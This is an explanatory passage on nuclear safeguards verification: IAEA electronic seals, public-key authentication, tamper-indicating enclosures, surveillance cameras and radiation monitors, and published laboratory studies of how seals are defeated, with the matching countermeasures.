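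The weakness is that anyone who can check a message can also forge one. This matters little if one inspectorate controls every reader. But if the IAEA, Euratom and a national authority all want to read the same seal and each has the key, none of them can prove to the others that a record came from the seal, since any of the three could have written it. If the host has a reader, it may be able to extract the key and produce reports of an intact seal after breaking it.

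Public-key authentication uses two related keys. The private key stays inside the seal and signs each message. The public key can check a signature but cannot make one, so the seal's owner can give it to anyone. The parties can therefore share a reader without giving each other the ability to forge messages. The IAEA made the same argument for its newer cameras, saying it could easily use them jointly with other inspectorates or states without extra security measures. It had already expressed a preference for public keys in its 1998 seal requirements, although signatures need more computing, a disadvantage for a battery-powered device.

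If parties share a reader, the host could alter it to show an intact seal even when the signature check fails, so each party should copy the signed data and check it on its own computer. The parties also need to know that the public key on file belongs to the seal on the container. Otherwise, the host could substitute its own key and sign false data. The parties must separately agree on who may send commands, such as one to set the clock.

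The IAEA is now making this change with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal (AUAS), where "asymmetric" means public-key. The agency finalized the design of a wireless version in 2024. In August 2025, in a report covering the period to 30 June, it said that the AUAS had started to replace the EOSS and was in eight facilities in four states. That count is the latest available in 2026. In *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), published in January, the IAEA asks for outside support to develop and deploy new containment technologies but gives no newer figure.

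The AUAS was therefore past the prototype stage by mid-2025, but still early in its deployment. Replacing the older seal, the EOSS, may take years. In *Lifecycle Study of the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS)*, US and German researchers (Smartt, Brotz and colleagues) examined how to keep it reliable for another decade.

A signature on each message does not by itself reveal that a message is missing. A host that controls the local network might withhold the one entry that records a seal being opened. Numbering the messages helps. As an additional safeguard, Spigolon, Sachy and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Smart Gateways Enhanced with Blockchain-Derived Techniques to Enable the Detection of Alterations* that a computer at the facility store the seals' logs in a structure that allows only additions, so that later changes become detectable.

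Some seals send their records by radio, which saves cabling and keeps inspectors away from radiation. The T-1 monitors a loop of plastic fiber and has motion and temperature sensors. The IAEA accepted it for one US facility. Sandia's Remotely Monitored Sealing Array (RMSA) has a public-key processor and runs for four to five years on a battery. According to Sandia's overview, the IAEA had not fully accepted wireless networks for safeguards as of 2013.

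### Tamper-indicating enclosures

Like metal cap seals, both passive and electronic fiber seals cannot detect an intruder who leaves the loop alone, drills through the side of the container and repairs the hole. A seal's own electronics are similarly vulnerable if an intruder can breach their housing and repair it.

A tamper-indicating enclosure is a housing whose whole surface should show or report penetration. It may be as small as the body of a seal or as large as a room. In its 2013 overview, Sandia said that containment was as important as the seal that closes it but still lacked attention. Smartt and Gastelum (2015), in *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, a Current Survey*, likewise found that researchers had worked more on seals than on enclosures.

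Some seals have a body that shatters. The Ceramic Seal, a loop seal about 25 millimeters high, has a body of aluminum oxide, which tends to break into fragments where metal would bend. To hide a break, an intruder would have to reassemble the pieces and restore a coating that glows under ultraviolet light. Conductive layers inside the body are meant to signal a break electronically, but the prototype's electronics could not monitor the wire of the loop. The designers worked with a team that looked for weaknesses as the design developed. Smartt, Krementz and Kuhn described the seal before its planned field tests, so its resistance to tampering was still a design claim. The IAEA also had a prototype seal with a glass body.

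Another approach is to run optical fibers or fine wires through the walls, so that drilling interrupts a signal. Smartt and Gastelum say the EOSS has fibers in its walls, whereas the IAEA's handbook describes a wire foil. The IAEA's DCM-C5 camera combines fibers with an anodized aluminum case. Cutting the case exposes the differently textured metal under the surface layer.

Oak Ridge's Whole Container Seal extends the idea to a conductive fabric that wraps around an entire container, including the back and underside, which inspectors often cannot see. Small circuits attached to the fabric measure the electrical resistance between points on it. In one test, Smartt and colleagues cut a 30-centimeter square of fabric down the middle, with one circuit on each side. A second before the cut was due to end, the resistance had risen about 2.5 per cent, from 5.29 to 5.42 ohms. It went off the scale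 only when the two halves separated.

This measurement shows a response to severe damage. A drill hole would presumably change the resistance far less. Temperature also affects the reading, so the team corrected for it with a reference resistor in each circuit. The team was still testing how closely to space the circuits.

Many enclosures depend on someone noticing a mark on the surface. Smartt and Gastelum warn that ordinary work in a nuclear plant can scratch or break these enclosures, which leads to false rejects. Sensors inside the enclosure avoid this problem. A light sensor in a dark cabinet, for example, can detect a hole, but the cabinet goes dark again when the intruder plugs it, so the sensor is useful only if it records the event in a log the intruder cannot erase.

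### Containers that belong to the host

An inspectorate can design its own equipment cabinets freely, but casks and drums usually belong to the facility, which may not allow anyone to coat, wrap or modify them. Inspectors then need to compare the existing surface with an earlier record. For metal containers, they can use eddy-current testing, which detects the changes in electrical and magnetic properties caused by cutting, drilling or rewelding.

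The IAEA also has a laser mapping system, developed by the European Commission's research center at Ispra in Italy. It scans part of the container's surface and builds a three-dimensional map of the cracks, pits, corrosion and dents. On a later visit, inspectors scan the same area and compare the maps. If someone has cut through a weld and rewelded it, the surface should be different. The method cannot reveal a hole in an unscanned area, so the choice of area matters as much as the laser's precision.

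Inspectors used laser mapping to verify dry storage casks in Canada in 2024, according to the IAEA's 2025 report, and tests continued at a store in Romania. The system is now available for general verification work. This shows that it is practical in a working store. The agency's descriptions do not include how often the system detects repaired cuts or wrongly flags untouched surfaces.

A laser curtain monitors the boundary of a storage area and detects anything that enters, so inspectors do not have to seal each cask. In a hall full of six-meter casks, this could greatly reduce climbing and radiation exposure. By the end of 2024, the IAEA had installed laser curtains at five facilities in four states, including a new one in Finland, and had completed a field test at a German spent-fuel store.

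The curtain returns to normal once an intruder has left, so, like the light sensor in the cabinet, it depends on a protected log. An unexplained gap in that log may raise doubts about every cask behind the curtain, whereas a broken seal raises doubts about only one cask.

Cables between instruments need protection too. If a sensor does not authenticate its own data, someone could cut into the cable and send false readings to the recorder. The IAEA has put such cables in metal conduit, which inspectors check by eye, and Sandia's 2013 overview called for a better method. In January 2026 the IAEA was still seeking outside help to detect breaches of unattended systems, citing conduit integrity checks as its example.

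## Cameras and unattended sensors

An electronic seal's log may show that someone opened a store at 14:10 and closed it at 14:50, but not what they did inside. Cameras can record movement inside the store, and radiation sensors can indicate what kind of material moved. The IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in 2025, according to Xinhua. They take still pictures instead of filming continuously, which saves battery power and makes the record easier to analyze, as Fournier explained in *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (2016).

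### From film to digital cameras

The IAEA had no cameras in its first decade. By early 1976 it had about 60 optical systems, most of them commercial film cameras, according to Richter. Two years later its main system was the Twin Minolta, which used home-movie cameras to take single frames. The later Minolta models held 7,200 frames, enough for one every 18 minutes over a three-month gap between inspections. Some inspectors had to develop the film in hotel bathtubs, with mixed results, until a dry process from Kodak made this unnecessary. Reviewing the film was laborious, and some viewing machines burned a frame if the inspector stopped on it for too long.

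Videotape could hold far more pictures than film. An early Austrian system stored 180,000, but it needed a lot of maintenance. In the late 1980s, as video displaced film on the commercial market, the IAEA had to plan to replace some 200 Twin Minoltas. The tapes gave inspectors many more pictures to review, and these were in black and white, whereas the film had been in color.

The table compares several systems by how often they could take a picture if their storage had to last 90 days.

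| System | Pictures stored | Shortest interval over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Minolta film camera, first models | 3,600 | 36 minutes |
| Minolta film camera, later models | 7,200 | 18 minutes |
| Early Austrian video system | 180,000 | 43 seconds |
| Digital camera, 660-megabyte card | 40,000–50,000 | about 3 minutes |
| Digital camera, 2-gigabyte card | 150,000 | 52 seconds |

The early video system held more pictures than a digital camera's memory card did three decades later, but digital cameras have fewer moving parts that can fail. They can also authenticate and encrypt each picture, detect changes in the scene and transmit pictures to an inspectorate. In 1998 the IAEA chose the DCM-14, a custom-built module that did all this, and based five surveillance systems on it. The IAEA's 2011 handbook says the agency had repeatedly looked for an off-the-shelf equivalent, but even the closest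 candidates would have needed expensive changes.

The DCM-14's main problem was age. By 2008 much of its technology was 10 to 15 years old, and its type of memory card was becoming obsolete. In 2005 the IAEA had begun work on a replacement, the Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS), with German and US support. The developers wanted color pictures, better radiation resistance, stronger tamper indication and the ability to take pictures rapidly for long periods. An NGSS camera can take one picture a second and record four fields of view, so it can sometimes replace several older cameras.

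The IAEA planned to start using the NGSS routinely in 2012. In August 2025 it reported that it had almost completed the transition to the system's DCM-C5 and DCM-A1 cameras, two decades after development began. It also reported availability above 99.9 per cent for its digital surveillance and other field systems.

### How often to take a picture

The IAEA sets the interval between pictures so that a camera takes at least two while someone moves an item. Inspectors can tell from one picture that the item has left its place, but they need two to determine which way it is going.

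If an item is in view for T minutes and the camera takes a picture every d minutes, the guaranteed number of pictures is T/d, rounded down. To guarantee two pictures of a removal that takes 30 minutes, the interval can be at most 15 minutes. With a 20-minute interval, the camera might take one picture 15 minutes into the removal and the next five minutes after the item has gone.

Inspectors can choose a shorter interval to be safe, but the card then fills sooner. At one picture every five minutes, the same removal would appear in at least six pictures, and a card that holds 150,000 pictures would last about 520 days. At one picture a second, the card would fill in less than two days. Fournier gives intervals from one second to ten minutes or more, with shorter ones in enrichment plants than in stores, where someone may have to install a crane before moving material.

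An unattended camera can run out of power long before it runs out of storage. If the mains failed, a DCM-14 camera could run on its battery for ten days taking a picture every ten minutes, or for one day taking one every minute. Either way, it would take 1,440 pictures, less than one per cent of what its card could hold. A portable version with more batteries lasted up to 100 days.

The calculation is reliable only if the estimate of the fastest possible removal is accurate. A host that found a way to move a cask out of view in 10 minutes could do so between two pictures taken 15 minutes apart. Some of the Minoltas could take pictures at random intervals, which made such a removal harder to time but did not guarantee a picture of it.

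A camera can also record in response to events. Scene-change detection compares successive images and keeps those that differ. A radiation detector or an electronic seal can trigger the camera, for example when someone opens the seal's loop. According to Richter, event triggering can reduce the number of pictures by a factor of up to 20. But a trigger that ignores small changes may miss a slow or partly hidden movement, which is a reason to keep taking some pictures at regular intervals.

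### How a picture becomes evidence

In a modern surveillance camera, a picture goes through roughly these steps:

1. A timer or trigger starts the exposure.
2. The camera's electronics digitize and compress the image and record the time.
3. The camera calculates a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a private key.
4. The camera encrypts the file to keep the facility's information confidential.
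5. It stores a copy inside its own housing.
6. If the state allows remote monitoring, a collection unit at the facility forwards the file to the IAEA. Otherwise an inspector collects it.
7. Review software decrypts the file, checks the signature and marks pictures for an inspector to examine.

The NGSS houses the optical sensor, the critical electronics and the secret keys together in a protected core with active tamper indication. This matters because anyone who could feed false images to the electronics before the signing step would get genuine signatures on them.

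Richter points out that if each picture is signed and stored at the camera, the cables, computers and networks that carry it can be ordinary commercial products. A contractor can repair them without being able to alter a picture undetected. If the network fails, the camera still has a copy.

A monitoring device may not keep its local copy of the data indefinitely. Richter describes a planned radiation analyzer that would store five days of data and then overwrite the oldest. If the connection to such a device stayed down for a week, the first two days of data would be lost, and the inspectorate would know about the gap but not what had happened during it.

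Remote transmission also raises security concerns for the host. Richter describes an option that delays each image by a fixed time but allows information about the camera's condition, such as its temperature and whether its housing is open, to be sent immediately. The IAEA then learns about a broken camera sooner than about a suspicious movement.

### Counting fuel in a running reactor

A picture of a cask does not show whether the cask contains spent fuel. Fournier reported that in 2016 the IAEA had around 160 unattended radiation-monitoring systems in more than 40 countries, with about 700 detectors and sensors. Before installing such a system, the agency runs it at headquarters for at least 90 days on simulated signals to find early faults.

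Continuous measurement is useful at CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, because operators replace small bundles of fuel several times a day while the reactor is running, in an area where radiation keeps people out. Many other reactors shut down for refueling, which gives inspectors a distinct event to watch. A typical CANDU has about 20 IAEA sensors.

The core discharge monitor continuously measures neutrons and gamma rays near the face of the reactor. A fuel bundle that has just left the core is intensely radioactive and produces a distinct signal above the background. The inspector compares the recorded discharges with those the operator declared. The background rises in proportion to the reactor's power, so the detectors also provide a rough estimate of that power. The monitor can also detect discharges during a shutdown.

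Further along the route to the storage pond, a bundle counter uses gamma detectors, each shielded to narrow its field of view. The order in which the detectors respond shows whether a bundle is moving toward the pond or back toward the reactor. Without the direction, ten passages could mean ten bundles delivered, or nine delivered and one removed, leaving eight in the pond. Two bundles usually travel together, so the software also has to separate their signals. Sandia designed an early counter that went into a CANDU reactor in 1975 and, according to Richter, worked for years without failure.

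Inspectors can compare the counts from the two instruments. If the core discharge monitor registers 12 bundles and the counter registers 11, inspectors know which stretch of the route to investigate. Simpler yes-or-no monitors cover openings outside the normal route, because a host would have little reason to send diverted fuel past the counter.

### Measuring enrichment through a pipe

Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors mostly use uranium with up to about five per cent uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90 per cent. The uranium flows through the plant as uranium hexafluoride gas, and a monitor on the outside of a pipe can measure its enrichment without a sample.

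Uranium-235 emits gamma rays with a characteristic energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts. Their rate depends on how much uranium-235 is in front of the detector, so it rises if the gas becomes more enriched, but also if there is simply more gas. The monitor therefore has to measure the amount of gas as well. In a pipe of fixed size, this is approximately proportional to pressure divided by temperature, which gives

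enrichment = k × (gamma-ray rate) × (temperature) / (pressure),

where k is a constant from calibration and the temperature is in kelvins.

Because the equation depends on pressure, a host could understate the enrichment by falsifying the pressure reading. If the sensor reads twice the true pressure, the calculated enrichment is half the true value, and gas enriched to ten per cent appears to be enriched to five. The host can do this without touching the gamma-ray detector, so the pressure sensor needs protection as well.

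The older continuous enrichment monitor gave only a yes-or-no result on whether the uranium was low-enriched. It combined the gamma-ray measurement with measurements of gas pressure and of the absorption of X-rays from a small radioactive source. It transmitted its own status twice a day and sent an alarm if it could not confirm that the uranium was low-enriched.

The online enrichment monitor, which the IAEA developed in 2015, uses pressure and temperature sensors to determine the amount of gas and calculates the enrichment level in real time. Its parts are in sealed boxes connected by special tubing, with a paint meant to reveal tampering. The IAEA first used it at Natanz in Iran in January 2016 and planned to introduce it gradually in other countries. Continuous enrichment readings allow inspectors to take fewer samples, but they disclose more about a plant's operations than a yes-or-no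 answer would.

### A genuine signature on a false scene

A valid signature on a camera image shows that the file came from a device holding a particular key and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but not that the camera was pointing at the real scene. If a host placed a photograph of a full storage hall in front of the camera and emptied the hall behind it, the camera would sign its picture of the photograph and send it to Vienna, where the signature would pass every check.

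Sandia National Laboratories' *Cryptography in Safeguards* (2013) lists ways a host might cheat, including disabling a sensor, replacing it with a doctored clone, and modifying, deleting or duplicating data. Signatures, time stamps and message numbers help expose altered or missing data and clones that lack the signing key. They do not expose a photograph placed in front of a lens or a radioactive source placed next to a detector.

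The IAEA's 2011 handbook lists a laser range finder, then still under development, for the DCM-14 to counter tampering in front of the lens. If the far wall is 20 meters away and the range finder measures half a meter, something is blocking the view. A range finder would not detect a dummy cask placed exactly where the real one had stood.

A simpler weakness is that cameras depend on lighting. If the lights go out, the camera will produce authentic but black pictures, and the host can blame a power cut. The IAEA therefore developed a battery-powered LED backup lamp for use in air and under water.

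The IAEA's practice of pairing independent devices also makes deception harder. A dummy cask may look real on camera but would not produce the expected neutron reading. A radioactive source might supply that reading, but the camera may record someone putting it there. To defeat both devices, the host has to produce a false scene and a matching false radiation signal at the same time. A state with long access to the building might still manage this.

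An additional problem with radiation sensors is that the detector usually has to be some distance from the electronics that sign its data. Richter concludes that the detector, the signal cable and the data module each need their own tamper protection. The planned radiation analyzer would also record the detector's voltage and current with each measurement, since interference with the detector should change those readings.

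### The one-time-pad proposal

Johnston and colleagues doubted in 2007 that the signing and encryption steps themselves were secure enough. They had four objections to standard methods:

- **Unproven security.** The methods depend on calculations that experts believe to be too hard to perform. A state has first-rate mathematicians and computers, and attackers have broken methods that experts once trusted.
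- **Access to the key.** An intruder who opens the device can copy the key. Johnston and colleagues did not trust seals to detect the intrusion, or the device to erase a long key in time.
- **Known readings.** The host knows what is happening in its own plant, so it can compare the true readings with their encrypted versions.
- **Computing load.** Standard methods were too demanding for the small, cheap processors they had in mind.

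One alternative starts from the one-time pad, a list of random digits that is as long as the message and is used only once. To encrypt the reading 1663 with the pad digits 3907, the device adds each pair of digits and drops any tens, which gives 4560. Nobody can work out the reading from 4560 alone, however powerful their computer.

But a host that knows the reading can subtract it from 4560 and recover the pad. It can then replace the record with 4107, which the inspector will decrypt as 1200.

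Johnston and colleagues therefore replaced each pad digit with a table that assigns a random substitute to every digit from 0 to 9. The device uses a new table for each digit of the reading and erases it immediately. In their example, 1663 becomes 2807. A host that knows the reading can tell that the first table turned 1 into 2, but not how that table would have encrypted a 5. It has a one-in-nine chance of guessing the substitute for one changed digit, and a one-in-6,561 chance of guessing all four if it changes every digit.

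These odds apply only if the host needs one particular false reading. Any substitute decrypts to some digit, so a host that wants to turn an alarming 9 into anything below 5 will succeed five times out of nine with a random change. Inspectors cannot tell from the tables alone that someone has altered a record, but a long series of such changes would look erratic, and inspectors could add check digits to the readings.

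Johnston and colleagues also acknowledge that readings taken after a break-in are less secure than earlier ones, because the intruder may copy the unused tables. Earlier readings stay protected even if nobody detects the break-in, because the device has already erased their tables. To make the copied tables harder to use, the device picks each table from a group of 100 in an order that depends on a two-byte secret number. It can erase this number in about two microseconds, but only after detecting the intruder.

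Inspectors must also generate the tables from truly random numbers and deliver them secretly. The team generated its random numbers by pointing light sensors at novelty plasma lamps. In the simplest version, the tables take up 16 times as much space as the data. This is easy to accommodate for a sensor that records a few bytes a second. A 2-gigabyte card full of pictures would need 32 gigabytes of tables, which is now affordable.

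A more serious drawback for treaties is that the method does not suit checks by third parties, because they could use the tables to forge records. The shared keys in older electronic seals had the same problem. The IAEA chose public-key cryptography for the NGSS instead.

The objection about computing load is now much weaker, since an NGSS camera can use public-key methods and still take a picture every second. However, the camera's security still depends on unproven mathematics. A conventional device can also protect its past records by deriving a new key after each one and erasing the old key, but this too relies on calculations that nobody has proved to be hard. If someone placed a photograph in front of the camera, the substitution tables would encrypt the resulting picture just as they would encrypt a picture of the hall.

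### Machine review of images

Inspectors also have to check the cameras' pictures for suspicious movements. If 1,400 cameras each took one picture every five minutes, they would produce about 400,000 a day. At one second each, an inspector would need 112 hours to review them.

In about 1981, Sandia built a machine to help inspectors review surveillance film. It projected the film and recorded on a video disc the frames in which the scene had changed. This worked where little happened, but at busy sites the disc often filled up and the review stopped. Later software let inspectors mark the regions that mattered, such as possible removal routes, and ignore changes elsewhere. It still could not tell a cask from a passing worker if both changed the same part of the picture.

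Deep-learning software, which learns patterns from many example images, can recognize particular kinds of objects. Between July 2024 and June 2025, the IAEA authorized deep-learning analysis of surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The agency has built the method into its new review software and, with support from the European Commission, is adding a tool for training models and a second object-detection algorithm.

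The IAEA's August 2025 report says the technology substantially reduces inspectors' review time, but gives no figures for the time saved or how often the software misses an object. Xinhua's account of the agency's November 2026 safeguards symposium mentions continued development of inspectors' equipment, but no new results for image review.

Under the two-picture rule, software that overlooked a cask in five per cent of pictures would miss it in both pictures only once in 400 removals if its errors were independent. But two pictures taken minutes apart show the cask in similar light, so an error in one makes an error in the other more likely. Taking pictures more often would therefore reduce misses by less than this calculation suggests.

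A host could also try disguising a cask as something the software has learned to ignore. Inspectors can guard against this by checking a random sample of the pictures the software did not flag. If they keep the signed originals, they can also run improved software on them later and may find a removal the first review missed.

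## Laboratory attempts to defeat seals

The largest published series of attempts to defeat seals comes from the Vulnerability Assessment Team, which the physicist Roger Johnston headed at Los Alamos from 1992 and later at Argonne, another US government laboratory. The team attacked hundreds of designs, from adhesive tape to electronic seals, and reported finding a way to defeat every one.

*Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) described how the team worked. The team included physicists, technicians, students, an industrial psychologist, an artist and a former car-body repairman. They first found out how people really used a seal by talking to junior staff as well as managers. They then experimented with the seal, collected ideas for attacks without criticizing any of them, ranked the ideas and developed the best ones far enough to judge whether they would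 work. Next they looked for countermeasures. The last four steps were perfecting the attacks, demonstrating them, testing them rigorously and testing the countermeasures, but these were expensive and sponsors were rarely willing to pay for them.

### Three samples of seals

The series began with *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, which covered 79 designs. Johnston and Garcia extended the sample to 94 in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2003) reported on 198 designs in *Towards Better Tamper & Intrusion Detection*, and Johnston, Warner and colleagues reported on 244 in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*. The table lists the three larger samples separately.

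| | 94 seals | 198 seals | 244 seals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated defeats | 132 | 289 | 393 |
| In critical use | some, share not given | at least 56% | about half |
| In nuclear use | not given | at least 16%, including seals under serious consideration | 19% (46 seals) |
| Defeats behind the times and costs | all | all | fastest for each seal |
| Mean attack time | 4.3 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
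| Median attack time | not given | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Mean cost of an attack | $56 | $126 | $78 |
| Median cost of an attack | not given | $8 | $5 |
| Correlation of seal price with attack time | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The first two mean times include slow attacks on seals that the team could also defeat quickly, whereas the third counts only the fastest attack on each seal, so the fall from 3.9 to 1.4 minutes does not show that the team got faster. The samples also cannot be added together, because the 94 seals include the original 79. The later samples probably overlap as well, although the abstract of *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) refers to "198 additional seals".

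All the times are for one well-practiced person. *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston 2006), a talk to a US–Russian working group in Moscow, defines "attack time" as only the time spent at the container. This excludes the time needed to devise the attack, which averaged 2.3 hours in the sample of 244, with a median of 12 minutes. Becoming proficient often took much longer. Individual defeat times in the sample of 198 ranged from three seconds to two hours.

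A seal's price had almost no relationship to how long it resisted attack. The correlation coefficient in the table, which can range from –1 to 1, is 0.10. Its square gives the share of the variation in attack time that a straight-line relationship with price can account for, which is one per cent. In the sample of 244, each extra dollar in price went with about 0.3 seconds more attack time, or about half a minute for an extra $100.

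A few expensive models can largely determine the slope of the line, because the most expensive seals cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. The correlation also covers only how quickly seals can be opened, not the traces left behind. An expensive seal might be as quick to open as a cheap one but harder to restore convincingly.

The samples also included few electronic seals like those the IAEA uses. Of the 94 seals, 28 were adhesive tapes and three were electronic. Of the 198, six were active. The evidence against tape, plastic and cable seals is therefore much stronger than the evidence against electronic ones. Johnston (2006) nevertheless argued in *Tamper-Indicating Seals* that electronic seals, as then designed and used, were not substantially better. They have more parts to attack, and inspectors tend to believe the electronic reader even when the seal has obvious physical damage.

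### Four levels of defeat

An attack that gets past a hurried inspector may fail under a microscope. Johnston and Garcia therefore classified defeats by the most thorough inspection that they would survive:

1. the usual or recommended inspection of that seal;
2. an unusually careful look at the outside;
3. a careful look at the outside and, after opening the seal, the inside;
4. examination with the best available forensic techniques.

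The attackers put about 15 per cent of the 289 defeats, or roughly 43, at the fourth level because they could not identify any method that would detect them. They acknowledge that such a method may exist, and the rating rests on their judgment rather than on 43 failed forensic examinations. The levels also simplify detection, which is a matter of probability, since an inspector will sometimes overlook crude damage and sometimes notice a subtle repair.

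For treaty seals, the level of a defeat matters more than its speed. A thief at a truck stop may have only a minute, but a host that owns the building may have three months between inspections, ample time for even the two-hour attack. The harder task for the host is leaving no trace for the inspector to find. A first- or second-level defeat of the IAEA's metal cap seal might deceive the inspector at the drum, but the Vienna laboratory should detect it. If inspectors check a seal only on site, a less thorough defeat may be enough.

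### Classes of attack

The team counted at least 105 kinds of attack on seals and grouped most of them into ten classes. Several begin before the seal reaches the container. An attacker can introduce a hidden defect during design, manufacture, shipping or storage, or use bribery, coercion or deception to get a duplicate from the factory. The IAEA scratches the inside of each metal cap itself, which makes a factory duplicate less useful.

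An attacker at the container may open the seal without damaging it, open it and hide the damage, or replace it with a counterfeit. Johnston stresses that a counterfeit usually has to match only the original's superficial appearance and apparent performance. If the inspector checks only the serial number, a copy with the right number will pass.

An attacker can also interfere with how a seal is applied, for instance by having someone attach the wrong seal or leave the door behind it open. The danger is greatest where the host's own staff attach the seal. Johnston, Warner and colleagues warned in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security* (2005) that few if any seals were designed for an installer with a hidden agenda. They suggested challenge inspections and procedures for keeping the used parts of seals.

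The remaining classes are aimed at what happens around the seal. They include:

- **Readers.** The attacker tampers with the device that checks the seal, or deceives it.
- **Electronics.** The attacker interferes with an active seal's sensors, power, signals or stored data.
- **Records.** The attacker changes the serial number on file or the report of the inspection.
- **Failures in the program.** The attacker waits for staff to make a mistake, or causes repeated false alarms until they stop responding.

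Attacking records may require help from inside the inspectorate. In 2005 Johnston and colleagues criticized the IAEA for doing little or no background checking on its employees, including those who process inspection data.

The team also counterfeited and lifted two kinds of tag that companies use for inventory: radio-frequency tags and contact memory buttons, which are small data chips read by touching them with a device. Neither was designed to resist a hostile user. The danger, according to the same paper, is "mission creep", in which a nuclear facility introduces such tags to count its containers and managers gradually come to treat them as a security measure. Identifiers based on physical randomness are meant to be much harder to copy, although researchers have attacked some of them, including ones built into silicon chips.

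### Blind trials and practiced attackers

Johnston and Garcia report that sponsors rarely paid for thorough blind trials, in which inspectors examine a mixture of attacked and untouched seals without knowing which are which. Most sponsors were content to hear about an attack, watch a demonstration or look at an attacked seal. For many of the defeats, the conclusion that an inspector would miss the tampering therefore rests largely on the attackers' own judgment. Johnston argued that extreme realism was probably unnecessary for attacks that were quick, simple and cheap, as most were. This is reasonable for testing whether an attack can be carried out, but the speed of an attack is a poor guide to how often inspectors will detect it.

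The team ran two related blind trials. At a symposium in 2006, it asked about 70 specialists in tamper detection to pick out the food and drug packages that a student had tampered with. They did no better than chance. In the other trial, volunteers tried to tell genuine impressions of clay seals from counterfeits the team had made with ancient materials. They were wrong nearly a third of the time, and they called too many impressions fake even though they knew fakes were in the minority. Neither trial used treaty seals or treaty inspectors, but they show that expertise does not guarantee detection and that people who expect trickery reject genuine items.

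Another weakness is that Johnston and Garcia do not explain how they selected the 94 seals, and nothing suggests that they sampled randomly from the more than 5,000 designs on the market. The percentages therefore describe only the seals the team studied. Selection is a less convincing explanation for why every one of them failed, because the team would have to have avoided every strong seal for more than a decade, even though over half of its sample of 198 were in critical use.

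In the laboratory tests, the attackers had practiced, and the seals were on a bench with no guards or cameras nearby. The practice is a weak objection to the results when the adversary is a state. Johnston and Garcia point out that real adversaries can also practice, that they may have more time and money than the assessors, and that most manufacturers give away samples. An inspectorate that controls its stock can make samples harder to get, but the host still has the installed seals in its own building.

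The absence of cameras is a more serious limitation. Johnston and Garcia call the interactions between security layers extraordinarily difficult to analyze. By a simple calculation, a camera that takes a picture every five minutes, at times the attacker doesn't know, has about a one-in-seven chance of recording a 43-second attack. But the attacker also has to remove the material, and a camera whose interval is set to catch a 30-minute removal would still photograph that.

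### What better inspection can do

Johnston thought that seals can be quite effective if people use them well, and that a modest seal used with great care can detect tampering better than a sophisticated one used badly. In the sample of 244, about 60 per cent of the attacks had simple and inexpensive countermeasures, and another 27 per cent had countermeasures that were feasible but more difficult. The remaining 13 per cent or so, some 50 attacks, had no feasible countermeasure.

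More countermeasures change how people install and inspect a seal than change the seal itself. Most inspectors, for instance, did not have an untouched seal of the same type to compare with the one on the container. In the clay experiment, the counterfeits were on average between 7.5 and 9.5 per cent smaller than the originals, a difference that is easy to miss without such a comparison. Organizations also threw away used seals carelessly, which supplied parts for counterfeits. Above all, Johnston wanted inspectors to learn the likely attacks on their particular seal and to practice on many attacked samples.

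These figures are estimates of what would help, and most have not been rigorously tested. They also assume that someone acts on the advice. Johnston and Garcia describe managers who were alarmed by an attack, relaxed when they heard there was a simple remedy, and then never introduced it. A remedy may create new weaknesses, so the changed procedure needs its own assessment, which it rarely gets.

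Inspectors also need training in how to deal with seals whose condition is unclear. Johnston and colleagues gave a rule of thumb that about two per cent of inspected seals raise doubts because of wear, manufacturing defects, mistakes, accidental damage or tampering. At that rate, an inspectorate that checked 15,000 seals a year would have about 300 doubtful cases. If it treated them all as accidents, a host could hide an attack among them, so the team advised users to decide in advance how to handle such seals.

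### New Jersey's voting machines

The computer scientist Andrew Appel began studying seals as an expert witness against the state in a lawsuit over New Jersey's voting machines. For decades, state law had required officials to put a numbered seal on each machine. After Appel reported on the machines' weaknesses, the judge asked the state how it would prevent tampering, and the state proposed more seals. According to Appel's blog account for Princeton CITP, *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008*, officials used three pieces of tape, a wire seal and a screw cap in addition to the existing plastic strap for the November 2008 election.

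Appel had read Johnston's work but never tried to defeat a seal. He obtained samples of the new seals, found that he could defeat them easily, and told the court how. In January 2009 the state abandoned those seals and chose others. Appel writes on Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton blog, that he worked out how to defeat all the replacements in a day or two.

This is useful evidence about how much practice an attacker needs. The Los Alamos times came from people who had attacked seals for years, whereas a determined beginner needed only days, including the time to learn. The evidence is less useful about inspectors, because Appel worked in his basement, unobserved by any election official.

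Appel (2011), in *Security Seals on Voting Machines*, agreed with Johnston that the effectiveness of seals depends on how people apply and inspect them. A machine with six seals needs six checks, which tired or hurried officials may make carelessly. The state responded in court by adding hardware and then replacing it, but neither step by itself improves inspection.

Appel's test was not entirely independent, because he was not a neutral party and had learned from Johnston's papers. But he used different seals in a different setting, had no stake in the Los Alamos program, and reached the same conclusion.

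### Anti-evidence seals

Johnston's team thought that conventional seals had a basic flaw: after detecting an opening, a seal must preserve the evidence until an inspector arrives, and before then an attacker can hide or erase the evidence or substitute a fresh seal. The team instead proposed storing a secret in the seal at installation and having the seal destroy it on detecting an opening. If the secret, which the team called "anti-evidence", is still there at inspection, the seal has detected no opening. An intruder has no alarm to erase, and even a perfect copy of the hardware is useless without the secret.

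One prototype, the Time Trap, used about $8 worth of parts and sat inside the container. It worked as follows:

1. When switched on, it chose a secret key, which the inspectorate also recorded.
2. Every minute, it used the key to calculate a new two-letter code but did not display it.
3. When its light sensor detected an opening, it erased the key within microseconds and permanently displayed the time and the code for that minute.
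4. The inspector who later opened the container checked whether the display showed the current time and the right code for it.

If an intruder opened the container at 13:22 and the inspector opened it at 16:00, the display would still show 13:22. The intruder could replace the display with a counterfeit that showed 16:00, but would have to guess the code for that minute. The code had two letters, each from a set of 13, so a guess had a 1 in 169 chance of being correct, or about 0.6 per cent. The inspector had to report the code to headquarters, which also proved that the inspector had looked at the display.

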